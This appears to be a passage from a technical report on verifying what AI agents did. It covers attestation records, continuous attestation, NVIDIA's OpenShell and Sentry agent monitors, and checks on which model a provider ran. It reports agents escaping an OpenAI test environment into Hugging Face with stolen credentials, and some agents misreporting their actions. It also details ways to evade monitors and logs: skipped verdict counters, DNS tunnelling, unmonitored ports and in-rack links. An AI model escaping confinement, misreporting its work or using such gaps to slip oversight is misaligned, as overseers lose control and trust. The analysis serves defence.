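The page includes an example record for a payments agent that uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and runs in a virtual machine on an AMD server. The record is a single signed Entity Attestation Token, a standard format for claims about a device or program. According to the page, each field is "independently verifiable" and a verifier never needs to contact the issuer.

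| Field in the example | Who produces the value | What a verifier can check it against | What remains the producer's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: provider, name, version, weights digest | The operator's software writes the names; only someone who holds the weights can compute the digest | A digest from the model's publisher, if it releases one | That this model answered the agent's requests |
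| Runtime: AMD platform, measurement | The processor, when the virtual machine starts | The processor's signed report and the hash of a known software release | That the software stayed the same after it started |
| Policy: hash, version 1.2.0, mode "enforce" | The software that loads the policy | The policy's text | That the software applied the policy to every request |
| Data class: "confidential" | The operator, or software that follows its labels | The data, or the rules for labelling it | The label itself |
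| Tool transcript: hash, count of three calls | The software that records the calls | The full transcript | That the transcript is true and complete |
| Build provenance: level 2, builder, digest | The service that built the software | That service's signed statement | That the source code does what its developers claim |
| Appraisal: "affirming", verifier, policy reference | The verifier | A result that the verifier has signed | The whole appraisal, if there is no signed result |
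| Transparency: address of a registry entry | The registry | An inclusion proof and a witnessed checkpoint | That the operator registered every run |
| Key: a public key | Software inside the virtual machine | A hash of the key inside the processor's report | That nobody else holds the private key |

The claim that each field is independently verifiable is too strong. A verifier can check the envelope's signature without the issuer's help, but the insurer would still have to get the policy text and the transcript from the shop. It would also need to see the data to check the data class.

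Only the runtime measurement comes from the hardware. The other values come from software, though the hardware can make some of them more credible. Suppose the insurer matches the measurement to a release whose source code it has read. If that release hashes the policy when loading it and copies the hash into the record, the policy hash is as reliable as the program. If the program instead copies the value from a settings file, the signature shows only what the file contained. The example doesn't distinguish values the program computed from values somebody typed in.

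The example also leaves out the processor's signed report, though it includes the measurement and a link. The name of the link's field suggests a list of expected measurements, but the link appears to lead to AMD's certificate for the chip's key. An insurer that had the report could check its signature with that certificate, but would still have to find the expected measurement elsewhere.

The weights digest is the weakest value in the record. An operator who reaches Claude through Anthropic's interface sends and receives text, but can't hash the weights. Only Anthropic, or a cloud company that hosts the weights for it, can do that. The AMD measurement doesn't help, because it covers the machine that runs the agent, not the servers that run the model. If Anthropic published a digest, the operator could copy it into every record, including records of runs that used a different model. The insurer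 would need a signed statement from the servers that ran the model, and the example contains none. Without one, an outsider would have to try to identify the model from its answers.

An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can compute the digest, and the insurer can download the same weights, hash them and compare the two digests. But a model's files can exceed 100 GB, and hashing them at start-up would take too long, according to *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US research organisation MITRE and two companies. The framework relies instead on authenticated encryption, under which decryption fails if anyone has altered the encrypted file, and it records a digest of that file.

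This protects the shop against an intruder who swaps the file. It gives the insurer less protection against the shop, because the shop may well hold the encryption key, and anyone who holds the key can encrypt a different model. A digest of the encrypted file also depends on the key, so the insurer can't compare it with the publisher's digest of the unencrypted weights. The framework also includes the model publisher's signature over the list of model files, which would be better evidence for an outsider.

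TRACE's policy hash, like VeriWeave Govern's, would expose a later change to the policy's text, which the policy name in an AIREP record can't do. The mode "enforce" presumably means that the software blocks forbidden calls instead of only reporting them, but it is a setting for the whole run, and the example contains no decision about any of the three tool calls it covers. If the agent asked for $450 during that run, the record alone can't show whether the software refused the request, let it through by mistake or never received it.

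The insurer would look for the answer in the tool transcript, but the record contains only the transcript's hash and the number of calls. Without the transcript, the insurer can't tell the hash from a random number. If the shop hands over a transcript and the insurer hashes it to the same value, nobody has changed the file since the software signed the record. The count is a small extra check, since a different number of calls in a matching file would show that the software had miscounted.

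The appraisal has a similar gap. The example describes it as "affirming", the standard term for a favourable result, and gives the verifier's web address. But the example includes no signature from the verifier, so software under the operator's control could have written "affirming".

Build provenance is easier to check, and TRACE's own Python package is an example. Its download page uses a signed statement and a public log entry to link the file to a particular commit and build script, so anyone can confirm that this script produced the file. The statement also lists the source repository as private, so when the project published the package, outsiders could probably identify the commit but not read the code.

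In the example, the record's issue time, stored as a count of seconds, converts to 23 June 2025, but the name of its registry entry contains 23 June 2026. This is surely a mistake in the sample, but a signature covering both dates would still be valid, so a verifier has to compare them itself.

### TRACE and network state

The example has no field for network state. The project's plans for version 0.2 list support for more graphics hardware. The August announcements describe a record of software, policies, data classes and tools, but do not mention the network.

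This omission is odd because OPAQUE presents the Hugging Face intrusion as a reason to adopt TRACE. In its announcement, OPAQUE correctly argues that written policies and sandbox settings don't prove which controls remained in force. Some of TRACE's fields would have helped, since they could have supplied hashes of the models' weights and of each test's rules, which are missing from OpenAI's report.

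The main question, though, was how agents in a supposedly closed environment reached the internet. An operator could put its firewall rules into TRACE's policy bundle, but the hash would only show which rules the operator wrote, not what traffic flowed. The transcript would help only slightly more, because an agent can make one tool call that starts a program, and that program can then open many connections that never pass through the tool interface.

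The framework by Spina and colleagues does include network traffic. Software on the server reports each attempt to open an outbound connection and compares the destination with a list of permitted ones. This would give the insurer a record of attempted traffic from inside the machine, as long as the reporting software still works. The record wouldn't cover the content of permitted connections. An agent could send data to an approved service, or hide it in the names it asks the network to look up (DNS tunnelling). The framework makes checking those names optional.

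### Attestation has to be repeated

A measurement taken at start-up can be out of date by the time a TRACE record is signed. If the shop's server starts at 9:00 and an intruder changes the running software at 14:00, a record signed at 15:00 still contains the unchanged start-up measurement. The page calls the record evidence of a verified environment, but the runtime field in the example can't rule out this case.

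Spina and colleagues therefore divide the evidence into three layers. The platform layer covers the processor, firmware and start-up sequence. The image layer covers the software and model files the operator has loaded. The runtime layer covers what happens afterwards. By default, monitoring software checks this layer every 60 seconds. It hashes tables in the operating system's core that intruders often alter, lists the loaded modules, and watches for unexpected programs and connections. If any layer fails, the relying party should withdraw its trust, for example by refusing to release encryption keys to the server.

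Some attacks would still escape detection. Spina and colleagues concede that an intruder with enough privileges can redirect the operating system's functions without changing any of those tables, and they ask operators to disclose such gaps along with the results. An intruder who made a change and undid it before the next check would also leave the hashes intact. The runtime layer has a learning mode, in which the server reports suspicious behaviour but keeps its trusted status, so an insurer should find out whether the shop ever switched that mode off.

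An outsider also receives less evidence than the three layers suggest. The framework places the appraiser, the component that compares evidence with expected values, inside the protected machine or right next to it, and only the signed verdict is sent out. This makes sense because a check may cover gigabytes of memory and the raw evidence may expose private data. But the insurer receives only a "pass" and can't repeat the comparison. It therefore has to establish that the appraiser is the right program, which requires another measurement and another expected value.

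### The lying publisher

A component called the publisher sends the verdicts to the relying party. A compromised publisher could hide, alter or replay them, which Spina and colleagues call the "lying publisher problem". Suppose the shop's server passes check 41 at 14:00. At 14:01 the agent connects to an unlisted address, so check 42 fails. An attacker who controls the publisher wants the insurer to keep trusting the server.

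The attacker could send the 14:00 verdict again, but the insurer's software would reject it, because each message carries a counter and the software has already accepted number 41. If the attacker sends nothing, the software stops trusting the server after a fixed time without a new message. If checks run every minute, two minutes would be a sensible limit.

Changing "fail" to "pass" should also be impossible, because the protected machine signs each verdict and the publisher, which forwards it, doesn't have that machine's key. But the draft is not quite consistent here, because it also has the publisher sign each message, including the status, with its own key. An attacker who could use the publisher's key could sign a message reading "42, pass". The insurer's software would catch this only if it also checked the verdict signed by the protected machine.

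The attacker could also drop message 42 and wait. By 14:02 the forbidden connection has closed, so check 43 passes and the attacker forwards it. The draft's rule misses the gap because it rejects a counter only if it is no higher than the last one, and 43 is higher than 41. The insurer's software should therefore treat a skipped number as a failure, as HANSARD's gap check does for messages.

Spina and colleagues add a public append-only log of verdicts, so anyone can compare the log with what the publisher sent. This works well as long as the publisher doesn't also control what reaches the log. TRACE's registry could serve the same purpose, but it can't reveal a session the shop never registered.

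### Tying the attestation to the connection

In a relay attack, a user can also receive a genuine attestation from a machine other than the one they are connected to. Suppose customers enter their bank details on a page that an attested server should handle, but an attacker puts another server in front of it. When a customer's device requests an attestation, the attacker forwards the request to the genuine server and passes back its valid attestation. Every signature verifies, and the attacker reads the bank details.

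The defence is the one that Private Cloud Compute uses, an attestation that covers the server's public key. For an ordinary connection, it works like this:

```
report     = processor's signature over ( measurement, H(server's public key), nonce )
the client = accepts only if H(key used by this connection) equals the hash in the report
```

The attacker can forward the report but can't use the genuine server's key for the connection, because the private half never leaves that server's protected memory. If the attacker uses a different key, its hash won't match the one in the report. The nonce stops the attacker from reusing an old report. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's service had allowed such reuse, among other faults.

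This check fails on many companies' networks because a load balancer or gateway in front of the servers decrypts incoming traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again. The customer's connection then ends at the gateway, whose key isn't in the server's report. Spina and colleagues say this affects most real deployments. It would presumably also affect a policy gateway like Traefik's, which has to read a request before it can refuse it.

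A company can avoid the problem by using a load balancer that forwards encrypted traffic without decrypting it, but it can then no longer filter individual requests. It can also add a second layer of encryption between the customer and the attested server, inside the ordinary encryption. Spina and colleagues report that some companies already do this, but that no standard for it exists. Finally, the company can attest the gateway as well, but the customer must then trust the gateway to behave correctly.

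When a browser or app resumes an earlier session, it skips part of the usual exchange to save time and may rely on an attestation from hours before. The draft suggests that sessions expire no later than the next scheduled check.

An insurer checking an archived TRACE record is no longer connected to the server, so it mainly needs to know whether the key in the record belonged to the attested machine. The processor's report could prove this if it contained the key's hash. The example omits the report, so the insurer would have to obtain it separately or rely on the verifier.

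### When the operator owns the machine

All of these checks assume that only the processor can use its attestation key. Researchers with physical access to the machines have extracted attestation keys from current server processors. Intel and AMD have responded that such physical attacks are outside the scope of these features. This limit is reasonable for customers who rent a server in a guarded data centre and mainly fear its software or its remote administrators, but it is much less reassuring when the organisation under examination owns the server.

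A shop that had an extracted key could produce a TRACE record with a valid signature for software that never ran, and the insurer could not detect this from the record. If the shop rents its server from a cloud company, its staff can't reach the processor to extract a key, but the insurer has to trust the cloud company not to help them. A large AI developer with its own data centres has physical access to the processors and, after an incident, may have a motive to forge a record.

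Spina and colleagues ask operators to disclose which organisations stand between the chip and the relying party. In the simplest case, the certificates lead straight to the chip maker. In other cases, a service run by the cloud company or the chip maker checks the hardware report and issues its own signed result. An insurer might accept the cloud company's service when the shop is the customer, but shouldn't when the cloud company is the operator. A machine can also use direct certificates for the main processor and a vendor's service for the graphics processor. TRACE's list of platforms includes "opaque", which users have to request from the maintainers. An insurer who sees it in a record should ask whose key signs the evidence.

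*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design based on physical security instead. It requires guards, access controls and inspections to confirm that staff have wired and installed the devices correctly. Inspectors don't have to examine the silicon. Signing keys and tamper-evident seals can still help, but the system never relies on them alone. Small, simple devices do the security-critical work, separately from the fast hardware that reruns AI computations, so the two sides don't need a chip that both trust. In principle, engineers could build the system from existing parts and add it to existing AI hardware. It places a much greater burden on an operator than a signed record does, and few shops would accept guards just to make their refund logs verifiable. The burden is easier to justify in a dispute between governments or about a frontier developer.

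### The transcript behind the hash

TRACE's example includes a transcript hash but doesn't name the transcript's format. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, an IETF draft by Birkholz and colleagues, could supply that format. They published a second version on 31 August 2026.

A record in this format is an ordered list of five kinds of entries: messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning and system events. For the shop's refusal, a tool-call entry would contain the tool's name and the requested amount of $450. A tool-result entry would contain the reply, and a shared identifier would link the two. A system event could record that the gateway had loaded a new policy. The record can also name the recording tool separately from the agent, so a reader can ask whether the agent recorded its own actions.

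With this transcript, the insurer could finally look for the $450 request, but it might still struggle to interpret the result. In the February version, the status of a tool result is free text, with "success", "error" and "completed" as examples. If one vendor wrote "refused" and another wrote "error", a program that searched for refusals would miss the second. Free text can at least record a refusal, which Emirdag's fixed list of outcomes cannot, but the insurer's contract would have to specify the wording. The contract should also require the time of each entry and the identifier that links a call to its result, since both are optional.

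The model's name is a label here too. The description of the environment covers the working folder and sandbox locations but not the network. The draft also allows for providers that encrypt their models' reasoning, which an auditor can then read only with the provider's cooperation.

The draft's security section says that a signature shows who produced a record but doesn't guarantee that the contents are true, and that an agent in control of its own recording can omit or falsify entries. Slides for the 125th IETF meeting made a stronger claim, promising "cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior". Software may wait to sign the record until the end of a conversation or a set checkpoint, and nobody can detect changes made before then. If a two-hour session had one signature at the end, the shop would have two hours to edit the record of the refund.

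TRACE's runtime could reduce this risk by recording the tool calls from inside an attested virtual machine, separate from the agent. The agent then couldn't rewrite the calls, and the shop's administrators would find it difficult to do so. The insurer would need to confirm from the measurement that this recorder was running. Calls that bypassed the recorder would still be missing from the record.

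The hash also matches only the exact bytes of the file. Birkholz and colleagues designed their format so that software can translate other vendors' logs into it, but translating a log changes its hash. If an operator hashes the original and hands over the translation, the check will fail even if the translation is accurate. Transcripts can also contain customers' personal details, passwords and access keys, so the draft recommends tools for removing them. If the shop redacts a transcript after hashing it, the insurer can't match the file to the record. If the shop redacts it first, the hashes match but the insurer can't tell what was removed. Hashing each entry separately in a Merkle tree would let the shop withhold some entries and prove that the rest are unchanged.

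Birkholz and colleagues warn that a transcript can also be dangerous to process, because malicious instructions preserved in it may take effect if another AI system reads it later. This is a practical concern for reviews like the one by METR and Redwood's investigators, in which a language model did most of the reading.

The draft recommends keeping the records for at least 12 months. The TRACE registry is append-only, so its entries could last far longer. But once the shop deletes a transcript, nobody can use its hash to find out what the agent did.

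## NVIDIA OpenShell and Sentry: enforcement outside the agent and its host

TRACE's example record has no field for network state, which was the central question in the Hugging Face intrusion. NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform, announced on 28 September 2026, addresses network state by placing controls on the route an agent's traffic takes. The platform includes OpenShell, open-source software that confines an agent on the server where it runs, and Sentry, a design that uses a BlueField-4, a network card with its own processor and memory, to watch and stop agents. Sentry is unrelated to the software company of the same name. In its launch post, NVIDIA (2026) argues that agents need independent security controls because agents at several AI developers had broken out of their test environments and some had misreported what they did.

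### What runs where

OpenShell puts each agent in a sandbox. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, the server's kernel limits the files and networks the agent can reach, even when the agent runs code it has written or starts other programs. Network traffic from the sandbox goes through a supervisor, which checks each request against the policy and either forwards or blocks it. The supervisor is therefore both the policy decision point and the policy enforcement point. It also keeps the real passwords and keys away from the agent, adding them to a request only after it passes the supervisor's checks.

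The OpenShell gateway starts and stops sandboxes and sends them their policies, which is a different job from that of the shop's gateway. The remaining component, the policy prover, analyses the permissions a policy would grant.

NVIDIA's descriptions of where the supervisor runs conflict. Its June documentation placed the supervisor "inside every sandbox workload", but in an October post, NVIDIA (2026) described it as completely separate from the sandbox. The design may have changed, or NVIDIA may have used "sandbox" to mean different things. An insurer should find out which description fits the shop's version, because an agent that breaks its confinement can reach the supervisor more easily if both run inside the same sandbox.

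Sentry is meant for the case where the agent gets past OpenShell and takes over the server. In a second October post, NVIDIA (2026) says that Sentry runs on the BlueField-4 and doesn't rely on the server's software. Its DOCA Tower component is a proxy that inspects traffic in both directions between the agent and the outside. According to an AI-generated summary above the post, Tower also decrypts the traffic and evaluates requests with OPA, one of the policy engines that Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested.

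Another component, DOCA Argus, reads parts of the server's memory from the card. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2026), a guide for the older BlueField-3, gives examples of what Argus can report: new processes, the network details of some suspicious connections, and SHA-256 hashes of running programs and the libraries they load. Argus collects this information without help from the server's own software, so an agent can't simply send it the hash of an approved program. However, an intruder who controls the operating system might alter the memory that Argus reads.

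Schneier and Kelsey's warning about log entries written after a takeover concerns a machine that keeps its own log. The BlueField card is a separate machine from the server, so its log can remain reliable after an intruder takes over the server, provided the intruder can't take over the card too.

### The $450 request on its way out

Suppose the shop runs its refund agent in OpenShell, on a server with a BlueField-4. The shop's own gateway, which applies the $100 limit and holds the payment key, runs on another machine. The OpenShell policy lets the agent send requests only to the shop's gateway.

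The agent requests a $450 refund. As NVIDIA describes them, the supervisor's rules can distinguish a read from a write, but refunds of $80 and $450 are both writes to the same address, so such a rule treats them alike. The supervisor forwards the request, the BlueField passes it on, and the shop's gateway refuses it. OpenShell's log now contains an "allowed" entry for a refund that the shop refused. NVIDIA's *Which agent runtime lets me replay or review all policy decisions* (2026) says each entry records the destination, the port (a number that identifies a service on the destination machine), the program that made the connection, and the decision, all of which would be the same for the $80 refund.

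OpenShell's log becomes more useful if the agent then tries to contact the payment processor directly. The supervisor blocks the connection and records a denial, which gives the insurer stronger evidence than a rule in a file, because it indicates that a control stopped at least one attempt to bypass the shop's gateway. The agent also lacks the payment key, though it might steal one, since the agents that entered Hugging Face used stolen credentials.

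The shop could instead apply its $100 limit on the BlueField. OPA can compare an amount with a limit if Tower passes it the contents of the request. Tower would then refuse the $450 request before it reached the shop's gateway. An insurer who looked for the refusal in the gateway's log would not find it and might wrongly suspect that someone had deleted it. The operator therefore has to say which component enforced the limit before anyone can know which log to check.

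The table assumes the first arrangement, in which the shop's gateway applies the limit.

| Component | Record it could produce | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Limits on files, programs and networks | The refund request itself |
| Supervisor | An allowed connection from the agent's program to the shop's gateway | The amount and the reply |
| OpenShell gateway | The policy in effect, its hash and earlier revisions | Whether the supervisor applied that policy correctly |
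| Policy prover | A result showing that the policy stays within a set boundary | Everything that happened afterwards |
| Tower, on the BlueField | The request and the reply, if it decrypts and stores them | Traffic over other links |
| Argus, on the BlueField | Hashes of the programs running on the server | What the programs sent |
| Shop's gateway | The refusal of $450 and the policy version | Whether the agent had another route |
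| Payment processor | Its list of payments, with no $450 refund | Why no payment took place |

An insurer would also want to know who the agent was acting for. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* describes an IBM product that works with OpenShell and can record the person as the subject and the agent as the actor. If the shop used it, an investigator could distinguish the agent's refunds from those an employee made personally.

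If Tower decrypts the agent's connection to a model server, the agent can no longer tie the server's attestation to the connection, which is the same problem Spina and colleagues described with load balancers. Tower could check the server's attestation itself, but the insurer would then have to trust Tower's result.

### Rules, routes and traffic

"The agent had no other network route" could be a claim about the rules somebody wrote, the rules the software loaded, the connections that physically existed, or the traffic that flowed, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

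| Fact | Evidence | Who can attest to it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules written | The policy file and its edit history | Anyone who holds the file can hash it | The software may never have loaded the file |
| Rules loaded | The policy in effect at the time, with its hash | OpenShell for its own rules, the BlueField for its own | A fault may have stopped a component from applying them |
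| Routes that existed | The cables, network ports and shared services | An inspector on site, while each device can report only its own ports | An unlisted cable appears in no device's report |
| Traffic observed | Connection records from the day in question | The supervisor, the BlueField and the receiving service | Each records only the traffic that reached it |

OpenShell handles the first two fairly well. An organization can keep its policy files in version control. NVIDIA also describes one command that lists the revisions applied to a sandbox and another that retrieves the exact policy in effect, with a verification hash. As in TRACE, the hash would reveal a later change to the text.

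The insurer still needs to know which policy revision was in force when the request was made. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell fixes some policy fields when it creates the sandbox and can reload others while the agent is running. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* reports that agents can also ask for more network access. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* reports that Salesforce has built a way for people to approve or reject such requests in Slack. A shop's rules could therefore change several times in an afternoon. The four items NVIDIA lists for a log entry don't include the policy revision, so an insurer relying on them would have to match the entry's time against the revision history.

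Someone also has to control who can change the rules. Agent Security Index's directory entry *NVIDIA OpenShell* reports that, as of version 0.1.6, released on 27 October, OpenShell gateways do not start unless the operator has configured authentication. If the shop used an earlier version, the insurer should ask whether it had turned authentication on.

No program can prove that a cable doesn't exist. A server can list the network cards it recognises, but an intruder may control the server, and the list would not cover a second machine with its own internet connection. Someone has to inspect the wiring and then make sure nobody changes it. The physical design for low-trust verification relies on guards and inspections partly for this reason. A shop that rents one server in a data centre would have to ask the data centre's owner for evidence about the cables.

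### What a watcher on one path misses

In NVIDIA's design, the BlueField-4 sits on the server's only path to the model. An agent can't choose another action without its model, so cutting this connection stops the agent, although programs it has already started may keep running. But the server may also be able to reach the payment processor by a path that doesn't pass through the BlueField-4.

NVIDIA claims that attackers cannot tamper with or bypass the controls on a BlueField. Separate hardware is a good reason to expect the controls to resist tampering, but whether an attacker can bypass them depends on the other links.

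Large AI installations have several networks. NVIDIA describes a north-south network at the front of a cluster and an east-west network that connects the machines that hold the graphics processors. Its BlueField Astra design extends the BlueField card's networking software to the east-west network. WWT, a reseller, writes that every flow that crosses Ethernet between racks passes through a BlueField-4, but this doesn't cover links inside a rack. WWT also varies the protections by machine, and its storage servers normally run the card's network-switching software without Argus.

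Suppose the agent breaks out of its sandbox on server A. If A has a management port that connects to the outside without going through the BlueField card, the agent's traffic through that port won't appear in the card's log. The log is accurate and complete for the path it covers, but the operator's claim about routes is false. If the agent instead reaches server B over a link inside the rack, and B contacts the internet through its own BlueField, that card records the traffic but lists B as the source. An insurer who asked only for A's records would miss it.

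Argus might expose some of this. It reads the server's memory, so it could find a connection that Tower never carried, which would suggest another route. Dai and colleagues caught omissions similarly, by comparing two records of one run. However, Argus examines only selected parts of memory and could miss a connection that opened and closed between readings.

An agent may also be able to reach other destinations through a permitted one. If the policy allows the agent to contact an internal service that can reach the internet, the supervisor and the BlueField may both correctly record an allowed connection to that service. A checker would need the service's own traffic records to find out where the data went next.

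NVIDIA told Reuters that the platform could have prevented the Hugging Face breach if it had been running during OpenAI's evaluation, according to Digital Trends' *Nvidia has a fix for rogue AI agents*. The platform may well have helped, since the agents depended on reaching outside systems. But OpenAI's network controls had already blocked one attempt before an agent got out another way, so NVIDIA's claim holds only if the platform had covered that second route and somebody had written rules that forbade it. Nobody can check this without a detailed map of OpenAI's network in July.

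### What the policy prover establishes

A person reviewing a long policy can easily miss a permission, especially when rules contain wildcards that match many addresses. The policy prover replaces part of that review with a formal proof. It uses Z3, a program that either finds values that satisfy a set of logical conditions or proves that none exist.

The operator first defines a ceiling, the most that any policy may allow. For a proposed policy, the question is then:

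```
Is there an action x such that
    the proposed policy allows x   AND   the ceiling does not allow x ?
```

An action here combines details such as the program, the destination, the type of request and the address within the service. Suppose the shop's ceiling lets the agent read order records and use the refund gateway, and someone proposes a rule that allows every type of request to the order system. Z3 could return "delete order 1207" as an action that the proposal allows but the ceiling forbids. If Z3 proves that no such action exists, the proposal stays within the ceiling for every action in the model, including combinations that nobody thought to test.

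This result is stronger than a test of a few hundred sample requests, and an outsider can repeat it without trusting the shop or NVIDIA. The insurer needs the policy, the ceiling and the prover's open-source code, which it can inspect. It could also write the same question for a different solver.

The proof covers only the permissions that the developers have modelled. Alexander Watson, a co-author of NVIDIA's launch post, built the first version to check whether a sandbox policy lets data leave and whether it lets the agent write when the policy's author meant it only to read. His *OpenShell Policy Prover (OPP) roadmap*, posted in April under the name zredlined, listed GitHub permissions among the things the prover already covered. Slack and other messaging services, MCP tools, and reasoning across several agents were still to come. NVIDIA's later description includes permissions that outside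 services contribute. A proof about the shop's refunds would mean little until somebody had modelled the refund interface correctly.

Reasoning across agents would fill a gap left by checking each agent's policy separately. For example, one agent might be allowed to read customer records but not contact anyone outside, while another is allowed to send emails but not read records. Each policy passes its own check, but if the agents can exchange files, together they can send customer records to outsiders.

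A bad outcome is also possible when the proof is correct. The shop might have set the ceiling too high, the gateway might have loaded an older policy, or a bug might have let the supervisor forward a request that the policy forbids. Z3 checks only the rules, not the traffic. The operator can use its result as evidence that the rules could not permit a certain action, but needs the supervisor's and the BlueField's records to support a claim about what happened in October.

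### NVIDIA's test of OpenShell

NVIDIA tested how OpenShell handles requests for more access. Biometric Update reports that the company ran ten 30-minute sessions and two lasting two hours, in which "challenger" agents tried to obtain write access to a protected repository on GitHub, a site where developers store code. An AI reviewer approved or rejected proposed changes to the rules. It made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one, a malformed proposal that included permission to write. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository.

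The sessions add up to nine hours, so the reviewer made a decision about every 78 seconds. One mistake in 416 is a low rate, but a company whose agents sent 10,000 similar proposals would expect about 24 wrong approvals. It would be unwise to let such a reviewer make the final decision, and the test is decent evidence for having a second, fixed check after the reviewer.

It contains much less evidence about how reliable that second check is, because only one wrongly approved proposal reached it. That proposal was also malformed, so OpenShell may have rejected it for its form and not for the permission it contained. If so, a well-formed proposal with the same permission might have passed. Biometric Update's account doesn't make clear which was the reason.

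Twelve sessions without a write are encouraging too, but twelve is a small number. Even if each session independently had a 22% chance of a write, all twelve would be clean about one time in twenty. The result also covers only one repository and the challengers NVIDIA chose. GitHub keeps its own history of a repository, so NVIDIA could let an outsider confirm that no write occurred. The reviewer's 416 decisions are harder to check from outside, because the records come from NVIDIA, which designed, ran and reported the test.

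The reported results concern OpenShell's control of permissions. They don't measure whether Sentry would detect an escaped agent, or how quickly Sentry would act.

### EQTY Lab's signed measurements

A second company, EQTY Lab, had already proposed signing evidence on a BlueField card. Its Verifiable Runtime, announced in March 2026, extends NVIDIA's confidential computing to the BlueField and uses Argus to observe the agent (EQTY Lab, 2026). The card hashes the agent's code and execution state, then signs the hashes with keys held on the card. EQTY Lab says that software on the server can't forge these signatures and that any "authorized entity" could use them to verify the agent's behaviour.

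This is harder to forge than an ordinary log. The refund agent's server doesn't hold the signing key, so taking over the server isn't enough to produce a valid record. EQTY Lab also keeps the policies in a separate control system, outside the agent's reach.

A hash of code is much more useful to an insurer than a hash of execution state, because the insurer can compare the code's hash with that of an approved release. Execution state changes as a program runs, so no list of approved values can cover it. The insurer would need the recorded state and a way to interpret it to learn more from its hash than whether the state was later altered.

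EQTY Lab's claim that the system cryptographically proves "behavior alignment" is too strong. If a guardrail model on the card wrongly classifies a $450 refund as acceptable, the card will still sign that verdict.

The March announcement describes a launch, a demonstration and a roadmap, but includes no test results. It includes praise from Ofir Arkin, but he is an NVIDIA security architect who later co-wrote the company's post on Sentry, so his praise isn't an outside assessment. EQTY Lab's software could give a customer a second developer's view of the evidence, but both developers would be using NVIDIA's card and Argus.

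### Checking Sentry without trusting the shop or NVIDIA

NVIDIA describes Sentry's records as tamper-evident. HotHardware explains the similar phrase "tamper-proof telemetry" by noting that agents can't reach the BlueField. That isolation is a reason to think an agent can't change the records, but it doesn't protect them from the shop's administrators, who choose the rules and may also manage the card.

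An insurer that trusts NVIDIA but not the shop would need an attestation from a genuine BlueField-4, known-good values for the card's software and rules, and an outside witness for the log. The AI-generated summary above NVIDIA's post mentions "attested telemetry", so at least part of this may exist, but the phrase doesn't establish that an insurer could obtain the certificates, the known-good values or the log.

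As with TRACE, it matters who owns the machine. If a cloud company manages the BlueField, the shop's staff can't alter the card's records. If an AI developer runs its own data centre, the same organisation controls both of the machines that Sentry separates.

An insurer that trusts neither the operator nor NVIDIA can't verify Sentry's records from the records alone. NVIDIA makes Sentry, the card and, in the reference design, the server's main processor. A chip's maker normally certifies the chip's keys, so NVIDIA could certify a false key, as Apple could for Private Cloud Compute. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* ("NVIDIA monitors NVIDIA") points out that one company supplies both the machines that run the agents and the system that monitors them.

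Records from other sources can reduce this dependence. A network switch from another manufacturer, placed beyond the BlueField and managed by someone other than the shop, could record the same outgoing connections. The payment processor could supply its list of refunds. NVIDIA could still be wrong or dishonest about what happened inside the server, but it would be hard to hide a payment that appeared in both records.

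By late 2026, outsiders could examine OpenShell much more easily than Sentry. OpenShell's code is public under an open-source licence and had reached version 0.1.7 by 3 November, according to Agent Security Index. That release moved the audit log entirely to version 1.8.0 of OCSF, a shared format for security events. The change makes the logs easier for outside tools to read but may break tools that expect an older version.

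HotHardware reported at launch that Sentry was available only on NVIDIA's own servers, and Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* describes it as part of a reference design that requires supported equipment. At least one outside company had access to some of the platform's hardware by October, since the AI-generated summary of NVIDIA's OpenShell post cites measurements by the cloud company CoreWeave on Vera, NVIDIA's new main processor. Those measurements cover how fast sandboxes start and agents finish their work, but not whether the BlueField catches an escape.

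NVIDIA claims that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds, but no independent test of this appears to have been public by early November. More than 100 organisations were working with the platform, which is evidence of interest but not of a security review. A useful outside test would send known traffic over every link in a rack, including the management ports, and compare it with what the BlueField recorded.

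## Checking which model ran and what a test measured

NVIDIA's BlueField card can hash the programs on the shop's server, but the refund agent's model may well run on another company's machines. Suppose the approved model is Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights Meta publishes, and the shop pays a hosting company to run it. The operator claims that this model wrote the $450 request, but the shop never saw it run. The shop only sent text to an address and received text back, and the insurer gets only the records the shop kept.

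The hosting company could save money by running something other than the model it advertises. Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 GB at 16 bits per weight. Quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits, cuts this to 70 GB at 8 bits or 35 GB at 4, and most answers still look much the same. A reseller can also substitute a different model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found substitution widespread among the unofficial resellers it audited. One sold access to "GPT-5", but its answers had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

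### What a customer can learn from the text

Asking a model what it is is an unreliable way to check which model ran. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several open-weight models to identify themselves. The models could give a family name such as "Gemma", but they correctly answered questions about their size or precision less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction could also make other models identify themselves as Llama.

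Cai and colleagues then trained classifiers to distinguish a model's answers from those of its quantised version. The classifiers were between 48.7% and 51.7% accurate, about the same as guessing. In earlier research, the same method was roughly 98% accurate at telling unrelated models apart, and about 80% accurate for models of different sizes from one series. Classifying text may therefore expose a reseller that passes off GLM-4-9B as GPT-5, but probably not a hosting company that quantises the approved model.

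Exam scores don't help much either. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit quantised version scored 77.8%. A dishonest provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model, or use the genuine model for some answers and a substitute for the rest. Cai and colleagues tried a statistical test that compares a batch of the provider's answers with a batch from the genuine model. When 20% of the answers came from a quantised model, the test flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one.

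A customer who compared a service's answers word for word with those from a local copy of the weights would wrongly flag honest providers, even with random word choice turned off. Over 100 questions, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' local copy. Some services also return the probability the model assigned to each token, which is much better evidence, but the provider decides whether to offer it.

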